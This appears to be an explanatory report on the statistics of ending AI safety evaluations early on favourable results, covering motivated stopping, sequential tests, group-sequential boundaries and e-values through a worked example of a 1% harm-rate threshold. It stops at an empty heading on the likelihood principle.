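# Motivated stopping of safety evaluations: when it is rational to end a test early on favourable results

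## What it means to stop a safety test early

A safety evaluation is a set of tests meant to show whether an AI model does, or could do, something harmful. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes such evaluations before it deploys a new model. At some point, each laboratory has to stop testing and decide whether to release the model. Suppose a developer may release a model only if fewer than 1% of a defined class of requests draw a harmful answer. It puts randomly chosen requests from that class to the model in batches of a hundred, and scores each answer as harmful or harmless. After every batch, it checks the running total and can release the model, withhold it or run another batch.

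The 1% limit is a risk threshold, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers some action when a model exceeds it. The report's definition of an evaluation is broader than the one above and covers any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after deployment.

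The example assumes a fixed class of requests and a fixed way of scoring, because "under 1%" means nothing without them. Kaur points out that changing the way of asking, the scoring or the sampling changes the harm rate even when the model stays the same. The example also assumes that the requests come in random order. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a proposal for deciding sample sizes during AI evaluations, the widely used testing framework Inspect shuffles its questions only if the user switches shuffling on. If a file of requests happens to begin with the milder ones, the first batches will make the model look safer than it is, whatever anybody's motives. The rest of this discussion assumes that the class is well defined, the order random and the scoring correct, and considers only the decision to stop.

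### Two ways to be wrong

False reassurance means concluding that a model is safe when it is not. In the example, the developer releases a model with a harm rate of 1% or more. A false alarm means holding back a model that is under the limit.

Standard statistical tests treat these two errors differently. A test starts from one claim, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if data like those observed would be improbable if the claim were true. The tester limits the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, often to 5%, but the chance of failing to reject a false one has no set limit unless the tester plans the sample size to control it. The choice of null hypothesis therefore matters a great deal, because it determines which error the test limits by default.

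For a safety test it should be "the model is unsafe". Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, set up the certification of language models in this way. Write *R* for the model's true failure rate and *α* for the highest rate the tester will tolerate. The two hypotheses are then

H₀: *R* ≥ *α*  and  H₁: *R* < *α*,

and the model earns its certificate only if the data reject H₀. In the example *α* is 0.01. Rejecting a true H₀ (statisticians speak of a Type I error) is false reassurance, and failing to reject a false one (a Type II error) is a false alarm. So the favourable result is the one that needs a controlled error rate. A developer that announces a pass should be able to put a small, known figure on the chance that an unsafe model would have passed as well. At a true harm rate of 1%, Kaur calculates, an unbroken run of 299 harmless answers keeps that chance below 5%. The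 figure belongs to a test with a single look at the end, and repeated looks can change it.

If a developer instead assumed that the model was safe until proven harmful, the least thorough test would be the easiest to pass, because a small sample would seldom provide that proof. Ten requests to a model that answers harmfully 2% of the time will produce no harmful answers about four times in five. Pesticide regulation has faced the same problem. The European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* starts the analysis of a field study from the assumption that the product does harm. It explains that when a study starts from "no effect" and fails to disprove it, people often read the result as a complete absence of effects.

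Passing does not show that a model is harmless. *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?* (Deluyker, 2017), a review of the same authority's work, explains that food safety assessment estimates the exposure below which a hazard poses no risk, and does not aim to show that a substance is perfectly safe in all circumstances. Likewise, a model with a true harm rate of 0.5% should pass the 1% test, but it would still give about 5,000 harmful answers to a million requests of the tested kind.

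### Stopping rules and optional stopping

A stopping rule is whatever decides when the collection of evidence ends, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015), a proposal for reforming the way scientists report tests, contains the formal version. If the batches of data are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, a stopping rule is a sequence of functions

*τ* = (*τ*₁(*x*₁), *τ*₂(*x*₁, *x*₂), …),

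each of which indicates "stop" or "go on" from the data observed so far. For the developer, one such rule would be: release the model if the first 400 answers are all harmless, withhold it as soon as 20 harmful answers have turned up, and otherwise go on to 1,000 requests and apply a limit written down at the start.

These functions take only data as input, so *τ* cannot depend on a rival's product announcement or the mood of a meeting. A developer that stops a test for such reasons still has a stopping rule in the loose sense, but nobody could calculate from it how often an unsafe model would pass.

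*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists several kinds of written stopping rules for AI evaluations. Under a precision rule, the tester stops once the margin of error around the estimated rate is narrow enough. Under a threshold rule, the tester stops once the data show with confidence that the rate is above or below a limit such as 1%. A futility rule ends a test that is unlikely to show a worthwhile difference, and a diminishing-returns rule ends one in which further samples barely improve the estimate. The threshold rule is closest to the subject of this report, because the direction of the result itself triggers the stop. This is not a defect as long as the tester has allowed for it in the error rate.

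*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) informally defines optional stopping as "peeking at the results to decide whether to collect more data." The term comes from research on extra-sensory perception. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, traces it to the mathematician Joseph Albert Greenwood, who in 1938 was looking for a way to correct the results of Joseph Rhine's laboratory. Rhine's team tested each subject until the success rate reached a level they thought significant, then combined the scores of successive subjects.

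The term "optional stopping" later came to have a narrow and a broad sense. Abraham Wald's 1947 book on sequential analysis, the branch of statistics that allows for repeated looks at the data, dealt only with plans chosen in advance that specified what to do after every possible run of outcomes. Scientists often work less formally, looking at some data and then deciding whether and how to continue. Shafer calls this "optional continuation" and reserves "optional stopping" for cases where the plan is fixed in advance. In the broad sense, "optional stopping" means looking at the data and then deciding whether to stop, which covers both.

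Peeking can have a legitimate purpose. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a method that gives a model the same prompt many times. Estimates of the failure rate settled after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and the paper suggests sampling only until they stabilise, to save computing costs. How safe this is depends on who decides what counts as stable, and when. If the tolerance is written down beforehand, this is an ordinary precision rule, but a tester who judges by eye may see a reassuring estimate as settled sooner than an alarming one.

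"Early" also has two meanings. A test can stop before it reaches the planned number of requests, or before the evidence is strong enough to reject the hypothesis that the model is unsafe. A developer with no plan cannot stop early in the first sense, which makes its decision to stop harder to criticise but no better justified.

### Motivated stopping and motivated continuation

People can use optional stopping for good reasons or bad ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of AI, called the bad case "motivated stopping". *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins by observing that psychological experiments tend to give people their evidence, whereas in life they have to gather it, which often takes time, effort or money, and decide when they have enough. Someone buying a house, for example, looks at one house after another, adjusts their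 hopes, and at some point stops searching.

Yudkowsky borrows a distinction from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. People ask whether the evidence compels them to accept an unwelcome conclusion, but only whether it allows them to accept a welcome one. Yudkowsky extends this idea from weighing evidence to collecting it. Motivated stopping is ending a search for evidence because the current answer is welcome, and motivated continuation is prolonging the search because the answer is unwelcome.

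Yudkowsky's example of the second is R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who insisted that nobody had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer. Fisher was a smoker and a consultant to tobacco firms. Yudkowsky offers the hidden motive as a possibility, and nothing in the essay could prove it. The case does show that a call for more research can pass for rigour. Yudkowsky replies that evidence is often costly and slow to gather, and that there is no virtue in ignoring the evidence one already has.

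A reader's comment below the essay gives an example of motivated stopping. Lazzarini estimated π by dropping sticks on a ruled surface, a known method, and got it right to six decimal places. According to the commenter, he worked in batches of a size that could yield the fraction 355/113, which is very close to π, and stopped after the batch that hit it. If so, the accuracy came from his choice of when to stop, even if every throw was honest.

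According to the essay, whether to suspect motivated stopping or motivated continuation depends on how hard the missing evidence is to gather. Stopping is suspect when the searcher has reached a comfortable conclusion but could still gather plenty of evidence quickly and easily. Continuing is suspect when the evidence leans towards an unwelcome conclusion and the searcher, before doing anything uncomfortable, asks for evidence that is hard to gather and cannot arrive soon. In the example, a developer shows the first warning sign if it stops after two clean batches when it has another thousand requests on file that it could run overnight. It shows the second if it sees 5% harmful answers and commissions a six-month expert study before it will draw any conclusion.

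Outsiders can use this test, since cost and delay are easier to check than anyone's state of mind. But it gives only grounds for suspicion, because evidence that is cheap to gather can also be worthless. For example, a thousand rewordings of requests that the model has already handled well would be quick to run but would teach the developer little.

### Four reasons for the same stop

Suppose the developer stops after four batches, with 400 harmless answers and no harmful one. It may have been following a deadline or a stopping rule that was fixed beforehand. Its staff may have judged that more testing was not worthwhile, or they may have liked the result and not wanted to risk losing it. The data are the same in all four cases, but the cases differ in what the developer would have done if the data had been different.

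| Reason for stopping at 400 | If 6 answers had been harmful (1.5%) | If 20 answers had been harmful (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline fixed beforehand | Stops, without grounds for release | Stops and withholds the model |
| Stopping rule fixed beforehand (the one given above) | Goes on to 1,000 requests | Stops and withholds the model |
| Judgement that more testing is not worth its cost | Probably goes on, as the true rate could lie on either side of 1% | Stops and withholds the model |
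| Wish for the present answer | Goes on | Goes on, or finds fault with the requests |

The reasons in the last two rows are hard to tell apart. After a mildly bad result, a developer that honestly weighs the drawbacks of more testing and one that hopes for better news both run another batch. They act differently only when the result is clearly bad, so an outsider who has seen one good result cannot distinguish them. A dated plan is evidence for the first two reasons but not proof, because a developer that fears a long test can set itself a short deadline or write a lax rule. A developer can also have mixed reasons. A team that is eager to launch will feel the drawbacks of delay strongly, and may sincerely report them as its reason.

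The wish does not have to be conscious, either. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) attribute researchers' reports of effects that do not exist to ambiguity about how best to collect and analyse data and to the desire for a significant result, not to malice. Experience did not correct the habit. In a later review, *Psychology's Renaissance*, Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) argue that psychologists went on running studies that were far too small because flexible analysis kept producing significant results from them. A safety team whose early stops always end in a pass could be in a similar position, at least until something goes wrong after release.

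Financial incentives for accuracy do not remove the effect. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, paid people to judge correctly which of two situations they were in, and the participants still gathered fewer samples before settling on the one they preferred. The paper also shows why it is hard to infer motives from behaviour. Patients seek a second opinion less often after good news than after bad. This could be motivated stopping, but it could also be because dire diagnoses are usually rare, and it makes sense to double-check a surprising result. A developer whose last ten models all passed has a similar reason to re-examine the test when the eleventh fails.

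Evidence on when to trust a test that was stopped early on favourable results comes from mathematical results, decision theory and philosophy, as well as laboratory experiments and the records of medicine and published research. The evidence specific to AI consists of developers' reports on their releases, written rules on testing, and trials of software that decides when to stop.

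## How stopping early changes the error rate of a test

### The 1% limit worked through

Suppose a model's true harm rate is 1%. Each randomly chosen request then gets a harmless answer with probability 0.99, and all *n* requests get harmless answers with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is 5.004% for 298 requests and 4.95% for 299, which is why Kaur's 5% test needs 299 harmless answers. A model with a higher harm rate is less likely to pass.

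This test is hard on good models. A model with a harm rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the limit requires, will still give at least one harmful answer in 299 about 26% of the time. The developer can allow for this by planning a longer test. If it runs 473 requests and tolerates one failure (one harmful answer), the 1% model passes with probability

0.99⁴⁷³ + 473 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷² = 0.86% + 4.12% = 4.98%.

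With 628 requests and two tolerated failures, the chances of zero, one and two failures are 0.18%, 1.15% and 3.65%, which again add up to 4.98%. The model with a 0.1% failure rate passes this longest test 97% of the time.

Each of these is a valid 5% test if the developer picks it before seeing any results. Suppose instead that it picks as it goes along. It runs 299 requests and passes the model if they are clean. If a failure blocks the pass, it extends the run to 473 and applies the one-failure test, and if that fails too, it extends the run to 628 and allows two. A model with a true rate of 1% now has three ways to pass:

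- No failures in the first 299 requests: 0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95%.
- Exactly one failure in the first 299 and none in the next 174: 299 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷² = 2.60%.
- Exactly two failures in the first 473, at least one of them in the first 299, and none in the last 155: (111,628 − 15,051) × 0.01² × 0.99⁶²⁶ = 1.79%.

In the last line, 111,628 is the number of ways to place two failures among 473 requests. In 15,051 of those, both failures come after request 299, so the model would already have passed at the first look. The developer wrongly passes the 1% model about 7.6% of the time if it allows itself two looks and 9.3% if it allows three.

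A developer can mislead readers about the error rate without lying. If it truthfully reports "one harmful answer in 473 requests", a reader who assumes that 473 was always the plan will calculate an error rate of 5%. The extra looks raise the 0.1% model's chance of passing from 74% to 98%, but the single test of 628 requests already gave it a 97% chance. The developer mainly gains speed, since it can often stop at 299 requests, but the risk of passing an unsafe model is nearly twice the stated risk.

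### Repeated looks in general

In 1969 Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how often a researcher who tests the data after every new observation, and stops at the first significant result, finds an effect that does not exist. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduced their results by simulating a researcher who tests at the 5% level whether a fair coin is biased, with 10,000 experiments for each limit on the number of tosses. The coin looked biased at some point in about 17% of the experiments with at most 50 tosses, 23% with at most 100 and 26% with at most 150.

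Looking at the data fewer times raises the error rate less, but the increase is not proportional to the number of looks. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the error rates for comparing two equally good treatments at evenly spaced intervals, and the stricter significance level that each look must use to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

| Number of looks | Overall error if each look uses 5% | Level per look that keeps the overall error at 5% |
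|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 3 | 11% | 2.21% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Without correction, the false positive rate is 37% after 100 looks and 53% after 1,000, and with no limit on the number of looks a false positive becomes certain. Ten looks at accumulating data produce at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 40% for ten independent tests. The rate is lower because each look shares most of its data with the one before.

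Researchers tend to underestimate the effect. Simmons et al. cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to having decided when to stop on the basis of interim results, and report that many of their colleagues thought the practice made only a trivial difference. In their simulations, a researcher who tested 20 people in each of two groups, and added 10 more to each if the result was not significant, had a false-positive rate of 7.7%. One who started with 10 per group, tested again after each added pair and gave up at 50 per group had a rate of 22.1%. Testing only after every 20 added pairs reduced this to 12.7%. An effect that is significant in a small sample may also lose significance in a larger one, contrary to a common belief. This happened in one of their example runs as more data were added.

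The same applies to safety testing, because a pass rejects the hypothesis that the model is unsafe. However, the effect on the error rate depends on whether favourable or unfavourable results prompt the early stop. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, a simulation study of experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, found that uncorrected stops on promising results gave a false-positive rate above 8% with two looks at the data and 11% with four. Uncorrected stops on unpromising results pushed the rate below 5%, but the experiments then missed many real effects. A developer that abandons a test as soon as it finds a few harmful answers may therefore hold back a safe model, but it does not increase the risk of releasing an unsafe one.

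Many Bayesian statisticians object that the same answers should be equally strong evidence regardless of when the tester planned to stop. This objection is about what evidence means and doesn't change the frequencies above.

### Wald's test

The first general solution grew out of a complaint about wasted ammunition. During the Second World War, the economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis worked for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which advised the American military. In Friedman's account, reprinted by QuantEcon, an online course in computational economics, the Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. The standard advice was to fire a fixed number of pairs, say 1,000, and choose a design if it did better in more than 53% of them. A Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, objected that an experienced ordnance officer would often see the answer after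 a few hundred rounds.

Friedman and Wallis suspected that a test designed for early stopping could beat the standard one, but they could not work out the mathematics, so they took the problem to Abraham Wald. In Wallis's recollection, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020), Wald was unenthusiastic at first. The next day he agreed that the idea made sense but guessed that such tests would be weaker than the existing ones. A day later he telephoned to say that such tests existed and were more powerful, and that he knew how to build them. *Testing randomness* (2019) dates the design to April 1943. The work circulated as a restricted report, and the government catalogue entry for Wald (1945), in *Sequential tests of statistical hypotheses*, is marked "No longer restricted".

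Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two exact hypotheses. For the developer, let them be a harm rate of 1% (unsafe) and a harm rate of 0.1% (comfortably safe). After every answer, the developer updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the answers so far are at 0.1% than at 1%:

- A harmless answer multiplies the ratio by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.0091.
- A harmful answer multiplies it by 0.001 / 0.01, which is 0.1.

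The developer stops and passes the model when the ratio reaches an upper threshold, stops and withholds it when the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise sends another request. If *α* is the tolerated risk of false reassurance and *β* the tolerated risk of a false alarm, Wald's approximate thresholds are (1 − *β*)/*α* and *β*/(1 − *α*). With both risks at 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

The ratio starts at 1 and reaches 19 after 326 harmless answers in a row, because ln 19 / ln 1.0091 is a little over 325. Each harmful answer divides the ratio by ten, and offsetting it takes about 254 more harmless answers. The earliest possible pass is therefore at request 581 with one harmful answer and at request 837 with two. The developer withholds the model if a second harmful answer occurs within the first 185 requests or a third within the first 440.

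A fixed test with both risks at or below 5% needs 628 requests here, while Wald's rule needs an average of about 415 for a model at 0.1% and about 250 for a model at 1%. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) finds similar savings in an idealised version of the problem where measurements arrive continuously. In that version, Wald's test cuts the average sample by between 36% and 75%, and the saving grows as the tester demands more reliable verdicts. According to *Testing randomness*, any test with error rates at least as low as Wald's needs at least as many observations on average, whichever of the two rates being compared is the true one.

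The test is optimal only for the two rates it compares, and real models can fall between them. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% is under the 1% limit, but this version of the test would withhold it more often than pass it, because 0.5% is above the rate (about 0.4%) at which the ratio tends neither to rise nor to fall. A developer that cares about such models would have to compare 1% with a closer rate, such as 0.5%, and accept a much longer test.

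### Boundaries for a few planned looks

Wald's test checks the evidence after every observation. *Early Stopping*, a set of lecture notes on experimental design, explains that few experiments can do this because outcomes may take months to arrive, the analysis may be slow, or it may be impossible to halt at an arbitrary moment. Delay is a smaller obstacle in AI testing because a language model answers in seconds, but it is still a problem when human experts have to grade the answers in batches.

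Group sequential designs deal with this by planning a small number of looks and using a stricter significance level at each one. Pocock's version uses the same level every time, as in the last column of the table above. He illustrated it with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed five times. At the fifth look, the *p*-value (the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the combinations were equally good) was below 5%, which would have been significant in a single test. But it was above the 1.58% level required with five looks, and Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

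His three-look level also corrects the developer's plan. At 2.21% per look, the developer may pass the model after 380 requests with no failures, after 570 with at most one, or after 736 with at most two. Adding up the three routes as before, a 1% model passes 4.3% of the time. The 0.1% model still passes 97% of the time, usually at the first look. The developer needs at least 380 requests to pass a model, instead of 299, and at most 736 to finish the test, instead of 628.

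Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a different stopping rule in 1979. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out their rule alongside Pocock's. Both measure the observed difference in units of its statistical uncertainty. Pocock's rule stops the test when this measure exceeds a constant *c*, whereas O'Brien and Fleming divide *c* by the square root of the information gathered so far, so the threshold starts very high and falls as data accumulate. With five evenly spaced looks and a 5% overall error, the first look requires a *p*-value of about 0.000005 and the last about 0.04. Early stops are therefore rare, and the final analysis is almost as lenient as an ordinary test. In the simulations of yes-or-no outcomes, one interim look under O'Brien–Fleming boundaries raised the maximum sample only slightly, from 500 per group to between 502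 and 519.

For a safety test, the choice between the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries depends on how much an early pass is worth. Pocock's boundary suits a developer that would gain a lot from finishing quickly. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes a lucky early pass less likely, so a team eager to launch has little chance of passing at the first few looks.

Both designs fix the number of looks in advance. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that restriction in 1983 with alpha spending, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) describe in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. The tester writes down beforehand how much of the tolerated error *α* may have been spent by each stage. *Early Stopping* defines a spending function *α*\*(*t*) as one that never decreases, starts at 0 when no data are in, and reaches *α* at *t* = 1, when the planned maximum is in.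 At each look, the tester sets the threshold so that the chance of a first false positive at that look is no more than the increase in *α*\*(*t*) since the previous look.

Suppose the developer that releases its model after 400 harmless answers, and otherwise continues to 1,000 requests, spreads its 5% allowed error evenly over the requests, so that 2% is available at request 400. A model that answers 1% of requests harmfully has a 1.8% chance of giving 400 harmless answers in a row, which is within that limit. At 1,000 requests, allowing up to four harmful answers adds 2.4%, for a total of 4.2%, while allowing five would exceed 5%. If the developer later wants an unplanned look at request 700, the spending function allows it to pass the model there with at most one harmful answer, which raises the total only to 4.3%. However, the developer may not choose when to look based on the results,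 for instance by adding an analysis because the last batch went well.

### E-values and Ville's inequality

A developer with a commercial interest in the outcome may not keep to any schedule. E-values give a guarantee that survives this. An e-value is a number, never negative, that the tester computes from the data and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) names the likelihood ratio as the simplest example, and Wald's ratio for the developer's test qualifies. If the true harm rate is 1%, the average factor by which one answer changes the ratio is

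0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × (0.999 / 0.99) = 0.001 + 0.999 = 1.

If the true rate is above 1%, the factor of 0.1 comes up more often and the average drops below 1. The calculation therefore applies to every unsafe model.

It helps to think of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the model is unsafe. Each harmless answer raises the gambler's money by 0.9%, and each harmful one wipes out 90% of it. If the model really is unsafe, the game is at best fair, and growing rich at it takes luck. The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 how much luck, and the proof takes four steps:

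1. Let *M*ₜ be the gambler's money after *t* answers. Whatever has happened so far, the next factor averages at most 1, so the money has no upward drift.
2. Let the gambler quit at any moment, by any rule that uses only what has already happened. Doob's optional stopping theorem implies that the average amount at quitting is still at most 1. A clever time to leave does not turn a fair game into a profitable one.
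3. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can be 20 or more at most one time in 20. If it happened more often, those cases alone would pull the average above 1. This is Markov's inequality.
4. Now choose the greediest rule, which is to keep playing until the money reaches 20, however long that takes. Step 3 applies to this rule too. So the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%.

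In symbols, for any error level *α*,

P(*M*ₜ ≥ 1/*α* for some *t*) ≤ *α*.

If a model is unsafe, the e-value in its test has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times simultaneously. The model passes only if the e-value is at least 20 when the developer stops, so neither motivated stopping nor motivated continuation can raise the risk of false reassurance above 5%. This holds even if the developer checks the e-value after every answer, stops because a rival has announced a product, or continues for months after a bad result.

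In this example, the bound from Ville's inequality is nearly exact. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* explains that the gap between the long-run error rate and the bound depends on how far the e-value overshoots the threshold. Here the e-value rises in steps of 0.9%, so it can overshoot by at most 0.9%, and a developer willing to test indefinitely would pass a 1% model between 4.95% and 5% of the time.

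The guarantee holds under two conditions. First, the developer must decide how the next answer will change the e-value before seeing that answer. It may adjust its bets based on earlier answers, but only for requests still to come. Second, whoever decides to stop must not have seen answers that are missing from the count. For example, the guarantee no longer holds if a colleague privately tries the next hundred requests and then recommends stopping.

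Several methods proposed for AI in 2026 rely on this result. *CELEUS* (2026) uses it to stop an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough, and *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses it to decide when an automated system may release its output. The checker's scores in the second paper follow no known probability model, so the method cannot use a likelihood ratio and converts *p*-values into e-values instead.

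### The price

The table shows when each plan first permits a pass, by number of failures so far.

| Failures so far | Single planned test | Three looks at Pocock's level | Wald's test | E-value of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 380 | 326 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 570 | 581 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 736 | 837 | 842 |
| Highest chance of passing a 1% model | 5% (one row only, chosen beforehand) | 4.3% | 5.3% | 5% |

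The error rate in Wald's column is slightly over 5% because his thresholds are approximations, and the error can be as high as 1/19 (about 5.3%). Raising the upper threshold from 19 to 20 removes the excess but requires six more clean answers.

If the model has no failures, complete freedom to stop requires 33 extra requests, or 11% more. Each failure increases the number of extra requests. If the developer can run at most 628 requests, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of reaching an e-value of 20, compared with a 97% chance of passing the single planned test. Raising the 90% to 96% requires a limit of 842 requests. In return, the model passes after 332 requests in 72% of cases.

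Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report a much larger loss of efficiency. They say existing anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice the sample to match a fixed test's power (its chance of detecting a real effect). In their main example, the fixed test had a power of 0.90, while a representative e-value test with almost the same maximum sample had a power of only 0.44. Their own method keeps the planned test and calculates at each point the probability that it will end in a rejection if the null hypothesis holds for all the remaining data. The tester may stop once that probability exceeds 95%. This needs a maximum sample only about 2% larger. They have filed a patent application on related methods, so they have a stake in the comparison.

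The two sets of numbers are compatible. The e-value above grows quickly because the developer guessed the good model's harm rate correctly and built the bet around it. With a poor guess, it would grow slowly. Holmes and Walker's method needs no such guess, but it takes longer to permit a stop when the model is clean. In the 628-request test with two tolerated failures, it would permit a stop only after about 546 clean answers, because until then a model with a 1% harm rate could still fail too often in the remaining requests. The method also requires a planned endpoint. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for e-values, in which a tester who commits to a maximum sample size can use a threshold below 1/*α* but may lose the guarantee by continuing past that maximum.

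A badly matched formula can make a test need far more samples than necessary. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) gives a method for certifying that a language model's rate of invalid answers to a given input is below a set limit, and the test can stop at any time. The method classifies inputs as feasible, infeasible or undecided, and those near the limit need many samples. Its bound adds a safety margin to the observed failure rate, and the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, the formula would require about 32,000 answers with no failures, nearly a hundred times what the likelihood ratio needs. The bound is designed for failure rates of any size and doesn't use the fact that the observed rate varies little when failures are rare. A developer that tried it first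 could easily conclude that honest early stopping needs too many samples to be practical.

### What no stopping correction repairs

Every guarantee so far concerns only the harm rate on the requests that the developer draws. If the test file leaves out the requests that cause trouble, the e-value will still validly climb to 20, but it will be evidence only about the harm rate on that file. A model that answers harmfully 2% of the time in real use but 0.2% of the time on an easier test set will give 332 clean answers in a row on that set more than half the time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that practitioners are commonly advised to assemble 10 to 50 cases covering edge cases and known ways of failing. Such a collection can be good at finding faults, but it is not a random sample. Even if it were, a model with a 1% harm rate would get through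 50 requests without a failure 61% of the time.

Discarding runs raises the error rate more than taking extra looks at the data. Suppose the developer runs the 299-request test, gets a failure, finds some reason to discard the run and starts again with new requests. With three attempts, a model with a 1% failure rate passes at least once 14% of the time, compared with 9.3% when the developer kept all its data and extended the run. With 14 attempts, the chance is better than even. Restarting an e-value at 1 after a bad stretch has the same effect, because the developer reports only the successful run. The reasons for discarding a run can sound reasonable. Simmons and colleagues mention researchers deciding afterwards whether early data belonged to a pilot or to the real experiment, and a safety team could do the same with its first batch. When Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher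 who could drop one of three experimental conditions, the false-positive rate was 12.6%. Adding a choice of outcome measures, a choice of statistical controls and one extra round of data raised it to 60.7%. They propose that researchers report every condition and, if they exclude observations, also give the result with those observations included.

The last problem arises only when the tester can change the thing being tested. A developer that sees harmful answers will often retrain the model and resume testing, whereas chemists whose drug fails in a trial do not alter the molecule and carry on with the same patients. If the developer keeps the old count, it is using evidence about the old model to judge the new one. Suppose the first version gives 325 harmless answers, which brings the e-value to just under 19, and the developer then replaces it with a new version. Seven more harmless answers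 will take the e-value past 20, and a new version with a harm rate of 1% will give seven in a row 93% of the time.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) presents a method for controlling how often a language model acts wrongly while in use, and the method's mathematics includes this limit. The method tests the hypothesis "unsafe" with a running e-value, as above, but divides time into periods. Its proof against false certification assumes that a setting that becomes safe stays safe for the rest of the period. Retraining the model requires a new period and a new count.

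Starting again from zero is necessary but may not be enough. If the developer trained the new version on the requests that the old one failed, good results on those requests are weak evidence about the rest of the class, and the test needs fresh ones. Each new version also brings its own 5% risk of passing an unsafe model. Unless retraining has made the model safer, a developer that tests one version after another until one passes is in the same position as the developer that discards runs. It can keep the total risk to 5% by dividing that 5% among the versions it expects to test. With five versions at 1% each, passing takes 459 requests without a failure instead of 299.

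## Whether the stopping rule matters once the data are known

The error rates above depend on what the developer would have done if the answers had been different. Bayesians object that this has no bearing on what the actual answers show. A Bayesian assigns each hypothesis a probability before the test (the prior) and uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the data (giving the posterior). Frequentists mostly don't assign probabilities to hypotheses, and they judge a test by how often it errs. The two camps have argued about stopping rules since the 1950s.

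### Two developers with the same answers

Suppose Developer A commits to sending 473 requests and will pass the model if at most one answer is harmful. Developer B hopes to pass its model after 299 clean answers, but the 120th answer is harmful, so B extends the run to 473 requests and gets no more harmful answers. Both send the same requests to the same model and get the same answers. By the earlier calculation, a model with a 1% harm rate passes A's test 5.0% of the time and B's 7.6% of the time.

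Now write *θ* for the model's harm rate. For A, the probability of this exact sequence of answers is *θ*(1 − *θ*)⁴⁷². For B, the same expression applies, multiplied by the probability that B went on when it did and stopped when it did:

P(answers and stopping | *θ*) = *c* × P(answers | *θ*).

Here *c* is 1, because the answers alone settled what B would do. If B had tossed a coin at request 299 to decide whether to go on, *c* would be ½. Neither value depends on *θ*. Bayes' theorem multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the data under it, then divides by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses, so *c* cancels. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (Gandenberger, 2017) gives the general derivation. Its example has two imaginary drug researchers. The selfish Mammona tests until the data look good or her money runs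 out, and the humanitarian Charis fixes the number of patients beforehand.

The result is the same if the developers report only totals. One harmful answer among 473 can occur in 473 places under A's plan but in only 299 under B's, because B would have stopped if the first 299 had been clean. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 473/299 whatever *θ* is. For both developers, this total is therefore about 7.2 times more probable at a harm rate of 0.1% than at 1%. A reader who began with a probability of 0.6 on the lower rate and 0.4 on the higher should end with 0.91 on the lower rate in both cases.

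The argument works only if the stopping rule depends on *θ* solely through the answers. Statisticians call such a rule noninformative. Deadlines and budgets usually qualify, and so does a rule that stops only on favourable results, since those results are part of the data.

### The likelihood principle

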